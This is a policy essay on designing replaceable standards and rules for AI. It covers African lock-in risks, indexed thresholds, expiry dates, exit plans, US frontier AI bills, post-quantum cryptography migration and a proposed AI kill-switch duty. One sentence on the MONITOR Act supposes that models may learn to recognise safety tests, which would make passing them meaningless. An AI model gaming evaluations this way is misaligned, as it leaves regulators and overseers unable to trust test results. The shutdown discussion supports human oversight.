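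Influence over the rules is a third reason to move early, but it mostly applies to countries that are already large, because suppliers listen to customers whose business they need. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes the position of countries that suppliers can do without. It cites an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine learning and language models, and notes that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

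Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements. All 14 strategies heavily emphasized development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's emphasized safety to a comparable degree, and six gave it little emphasis. Dependence on foreign technology, the risk closest to lock-in, hardly came up. Iluobe and Selvan warn that choices about infrastructure and governance are hard to reverse once established, and that African governments are narrowing their future options by not thinking about them now.

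The warning is reasonable, but the essay does not test it. Iluobe and Selvan studied what governments said about AI, not what they had bought, so they cannot show that any country has become locked in. Their grading of the documents also relies a good deal on judgement. The French and Japanese cases suggest that a national lead in an older technology fades within several years once competitors can enter the market. The worst outcome for a poor country might instead be a single deal that covers every layer, signed when it has no engineers to judge the terms and no other bidder.

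Waiting would not give such a country more say in the rules, because others will write them in the meantime. Using AI might give it a little more, if it learns things that outsiders do not know. Iluobe and Selvan cite research which found that safety tests designed in rich countries do not work reliably in African conditions, partly because so many languages are spoken there. An African government could write tests for its own languages and clinics only after trying some AI models, but those tests would then be useful with any supplier's model.

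## How can a standard be made easier to replace?

How hard a standard is to replace depends partly on how lawmakers write the rule that adopts it. South Korea's rules on banking software included no plan for a successor and no quick way to approve an alternative. A government can provide for both at the start, but each way of doing so has drawbacks.

### Requiring a result

A technology-neutral rule lets companies change methods without waiting for a change in the law. The European Union wrote such a rule for online payments. Since September 2019, customers have had to prove who they are in two of three ways: with something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Many banks first sent codes by text message and later moved to apps under the same law.

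The main objection is that such rules are vague. Before the European rule took effect, companies disagreed about what satisfied it. The European Banking Authority had to explain that the numbers printed on a payment card prove neither knowledge nor possession. Regulators then gave companies until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments.

More detail would have avoided that argument but would have become outdated sooner. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) likewise argue that detailed AI specifications give developers clear guidance but are more likely to become obsolete. A regulator can publish examples of methods that are sure to comply and still allow others, as long as it accepts them in practice.

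### Numbers that someone can revise

If a rule needs a number, parliament can let a regulator change that number or tie it to an index. In 2000 the US Congress required companies to report mergers worth more than $50 million, and told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the threshold every year from 2005 in line with the size of the economy. The threshold had reached $126.4 million by 2025 without another vote.

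Indexing a number is a more reliable way to keep it current than giving officials the power to revise it, because they may not use that power. American banks have to report large cash transactions to the Treasury, which set the threshold at 10,000 dollars in 1972. The Treasury could have raised the threshold, but left it unchanged for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold.

Compute thresholds for AI are harder to tie to an index, since the right number may rise or fall depending on what the threshold is for. A law could instead require the regulator to decide every year whether to keep or change the number, and to publish the decision with its reasons. One objection is that making the number easier to change also makes it easier to lobby over. Companies also plan large training runs months ahead, so they need some notice before the number changes.

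### Expiry and review dates

When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to remove it.

A draft bill that two US House members released in June 2026 has an expiry date of this kind. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But if the federal rules proved weak, the states would regain their powers after three years without having to persuade Congress.

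Expiry dates can also make it safer to choose a standard early. In the earlier ten-year example, an early mandate made sense up to a switching cost of 16, but three years of parliamentary delay lowered that limit to 1. If the mandate ended automatically after two years, the limit would go back to 16.

However, a useful rule can expire by accident. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, American security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick Senate vote. A review date avoids this because the rule stays in force during the review, though officials can ignore the findings. A third option is to make the duty permanent and let only the technical annex expire.

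### Accepting more than one standard

If a regulator accepts several standards, newer ones can come into use before anyone has to abandon the old one. Under a trade agreement that took effect in 2012, South Korea let each American carmaker sell up to 25,000 cars a year that met American safety standards instead of Korean ones. Accepting another standard removes a barrier to selling a product but does not create demand for it. When the limit rose to 50,000 in 2019, no American carmaker had been importing even 25,000.

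Somebody also has to decide which standards are equivalent to the existing one. South Korea's 2010 opening to alternatives in banking failed because the committee responsible for approving them approved none. A law could set a deadline for each decision and let the applicant go ahead if the regulator misses it, but this is risky where a bad method could do serious harm.

Cars built to different safety standards can share a road, but systems that have to exchange messages may not work together if they follow different standards. If they don't, the regulator has to require a common interface or accept a divided market.

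### Planning the exit before signing

Governments can use their own contracts to make it easier to switch suppliers. In an April 2025 memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to include protections against lock-in in their AI contracts, including terms on moving data and models to another supplier. The memo exempted national security systems, so it did not cover the Pentagon's classified work, where replacing Claude took seven months.

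An exit plan should list what depends on the supplier, who owns the data and fine-tuning examples, and what help the supplier must give when the contract ends. The plan may be out of date by the time anyone needs it. A yearly rehearsal, in which staff run part of the work on another model, would reveal the errors. Suppose the rehearsal costs 200,000 dollars, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of having to leave, and a rehearsed exit would be 3 million dollars cheaper. The expected saving is 300,000 dollars a year, so the rehearsal is worthwhile. If the chance of leaving is only 5 per cent, the expected saving falls to 150,000 dollars, which is less than the rehearsal costs.

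There seems to be little evidence on whether such clauses make switching faster. The Pentagon's experience suggests that security approvals take up much of the time, and a contract with the supplier cannot shorten those. But a government could approve a second supplier in advance.

### Who should write the fast-moving parts?

These remedies don't settle who should write and update the technical detail. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study. Some wrote standards at formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), others worked at rival institutions such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry. Roberts and Ziosi chose people with varied positions because those who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

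The interviews were about standards for fairness in large language models. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Some interviewees thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Values also differ between countries. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain.

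Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" matters, such as well-established problems and general management procedures. Faster institutions, such as government AI safety institutes and the consortium MLCommons, would write "leading-edge" specifications, such as the details of a test for a new model. A formal standard might then require a company to test for bias and document the results, while an institute supplied the test and replaced it when necessary.

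The proposal fits the history of the EU's AI standards, where the committee finished a standard on management procedures first, but it is untested. The study gathered opinions about one problem, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of AI standards, and it did not compare results under different arrangements. Links between the formal bodies and the safety institutes also appeared weak. The faster institutions work more closely with AI companies, so moving the detail to these institutions could give the companies more influence over it.

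Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic, arguing that voluntary private standards adapt faster than government regulation. They accept, though, that industry may capture these standards and that nobody has to follow them. The evidence is mixed. MCP has changed faster than any parliament could have changed a law. But the EU's first AI standard took slightly longer to go from request to citation than the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force. That standard had to satisfy a law, so it was not the purely voluntary kind that Mueller and Yoo prefer. Speed seems to depend less on whether a standards body is private than on how many people must agree and what legal weight their decision will have.

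### What the American bills would fix in law

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 differ in what they write into statute and what they leave to a regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI. All three would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force.

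| Bill | Fixed in the statute | Left to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent organisations | Details of the evaluations; there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release; evaluation by independent organisations | Details of the evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; tests before internal or external use; liability for harm to third parties | Safety standards; limits on the growth of capabilities; the level of human oversight |

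The FRONTIER Act contains the least that could become outdated, but it also does the least to restrain a weak regulator. Its content has already changed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which set different duties for developers of different sizes and aimed to replace differing state rules.

The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval does not depend on a particular technology, but an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If models learn to recognise those tests, passing them will no longer show much, but the law will still require the licence.

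The SAFE AI Act specifies more but also leaves more to the regulator. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or what goes into developing them, without writing any number into the statute. Liability for unintended actions should also remain useful as the technology changes, because a developer has to pay for harm whatever method caused it. The Act's weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most measures would start only after 18 months. By then, the largest training runs would use almost ten times as much computation, based on Epoch AI's projection of 4.6-fold yearly growth.

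### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Governments and companies are now testing several of these remedies on public-key cryptography, which is very widely used. Secure websites, bank transfers and software updates rely on it, and it was the basis of the digital signatures that Korean banks used. It also allows key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. The common methods depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve them.

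Post-quantum cryptography depends on different mathematical problems from those behind current encryption, and quantum computers are not known to solve them quickly. The change is urgent even though no quantum computer can yet break current encryption. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), NIST warns that an adversary can store encrypted data today and decrypt it years later.

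Crypto-agility is the ability to change cryptographic algorithms without rebuilding the system that uses them. Suppose a program calls ECDSA, a common signature algorithm, in hundreds of places and reserves 64 bytes for each signature. ML-DSA, the main American post-quantum standard for signatures, needs at least 2,420 bytes, so programmers would have to find and rewrite the code in each place. In an agile design, the program calls a separate component to sign the message. The component adds a label identifying the algorithm, and the program accepts signatures of different lengths. To change algorithms, programmers replace the component and update the list of permitted algorithms.

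Agility can be dangerous if systems still accept old methods. In 2015, many websites still accepted the weak keys that old American export rules had required, and researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers into using them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several unapproved methods.

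A June 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to an earlier date. *Trump Signs EOs Advancing Quantum Technology, Post-Quantum Cybersecurity* (Jamison, 2026) gives separate dates for keys and signatures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) also mentions a pilot project.

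| Deadline | What should happen |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems |
| 31 December 2027 | The Commerce Department completes its pilot |
| 2029 | Google completes its move |
| 31 December 2030 | The most important federal systems change key establishment |
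| 31 December 2031 | The same systems change digital signatures |

The order also makes agencies plan their move to post-quantum encryption. Each agency had 30 days to name someone responsible for the move, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that agencies must also review their inventories of important systems and submit a migration plan to OMB. Agencies could have written these plans more easily when they bought the systems.

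AI then made the existing methods look less safe. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish their own move to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that, before the announcement, experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition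 to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The new algorithms may also have to be replaced one day. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic also published an attack that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM, the main American standard for key establishment, and ML-DSA. The attack is not practical, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

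NIST had prepared for such a setback by accepting more than one standard. Its second signature standard, SLH-DSA, uses different mathematics from ML-DSA, and in 2025 it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whose comment Willison (2026) reposted in July, thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because researchers could find weak candidates while the world was still choosing replacements.

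It is too early to say whether agility has made the move easier. If Anthropic and OpenAI finish by mid-2027, that will suggest their earlier schedule reflected priorities more than technical difficulty. But both have skilled engineers and fairly new software, and Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing cryptography, told Otto that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources would find the move hardest. The NSA also tells operators to deal separately with equipment they cannot update. Planning cannot make such equipment agile, so the January purchasing rule may help the next transition more than this one.

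South Korea has again chosen its own algorithms. A national competition that ended in January 2025 selected HAETAE and AIMer for signatures and SMAUG-T and NTRU+ for key establishment. A 2023 government plan aims to complete the country's move by 2035, later than the new American dates.

Domestic algorithms give South Korea expertise and a possible fallback, but three of the four rely on lattices, the same broad family of mathematics as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A major advance in attacking lattices could therefore threaten both Korean and American standards. If public bodies or banks had to use only the Korean algorithms and foreign browsers did not support them, customers might also need extra software again, as they did with SEED. South Korea can avoid this by accepting the international algorithms from the start instead of waiting decades as it did with AES.

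### When a safety rule should be hard to change

A rule that officials can easily improve is also easy for them to weaken, especially when the companies it restrains are rich and the harm it prevents is rare. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked the US Senate for mandatory safety standards set by the government, not AI companies. They also wanted federal law to set minimum protections that states could add to but not remove.

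A weak law can also last too long. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could forestall stronger regulation later. The article is an opinion piece, but its prediction is plausible because legislators who have just passed one AI law may not want to reopen the subject soon.

One solution is to allow changes in only one direction. American law lets the Energy Department tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but forbids it to loosen them. In 2025 the department still proposed to withdraw or weaken many of the standards, so courts are needed to enforce a rule like this.

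One-way rules, which can be tightened but not loosened, suit goals better than methods. If South Korea had forbidden its regulator to loosen any banking security requirement, the regulator could not have dropped compulsory keyboard protection, even for a bank with a safer login. A law can instead make protecting customers from fraud a permanent goal and let the regulator change the methods.

The distinction between a goal and a method is harder to apply to an emergency stop for AI. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The requirement looks like a goal because it does not prescribe how to build the switch, but it is also a method of preventing catastrophic harm.

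One way to decide whether a requirement belongs in statute is to ask whether a company that achieved the broader goal by other means should be excused from it. A bank that prevents fraud without keyboard protection should be excused, because the protection has no other purpose. An AI developer that believes its model is safe should still have to be able to stop it, in case that belief is wrong. This is a good reason to put that requirement in the statute, where a regulator under pressure cannot waive it.

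The details of how to shut a model down should be left to the regulator, which could set response times for different uses, check them in regular drills, and change them as the technology changes. Suddenly shutting down a model that helps to run a hospital could hurt people, so the safest response there might be to hand its work over gradually. Developers also cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so a permanent duty to be able to shut down every copy, read strictly, would ban the release of any such model powerful enough to fall under the law. Congress should decide openly whether to ban those releases, instead of letting the answer depend on how the word "capability" is read.
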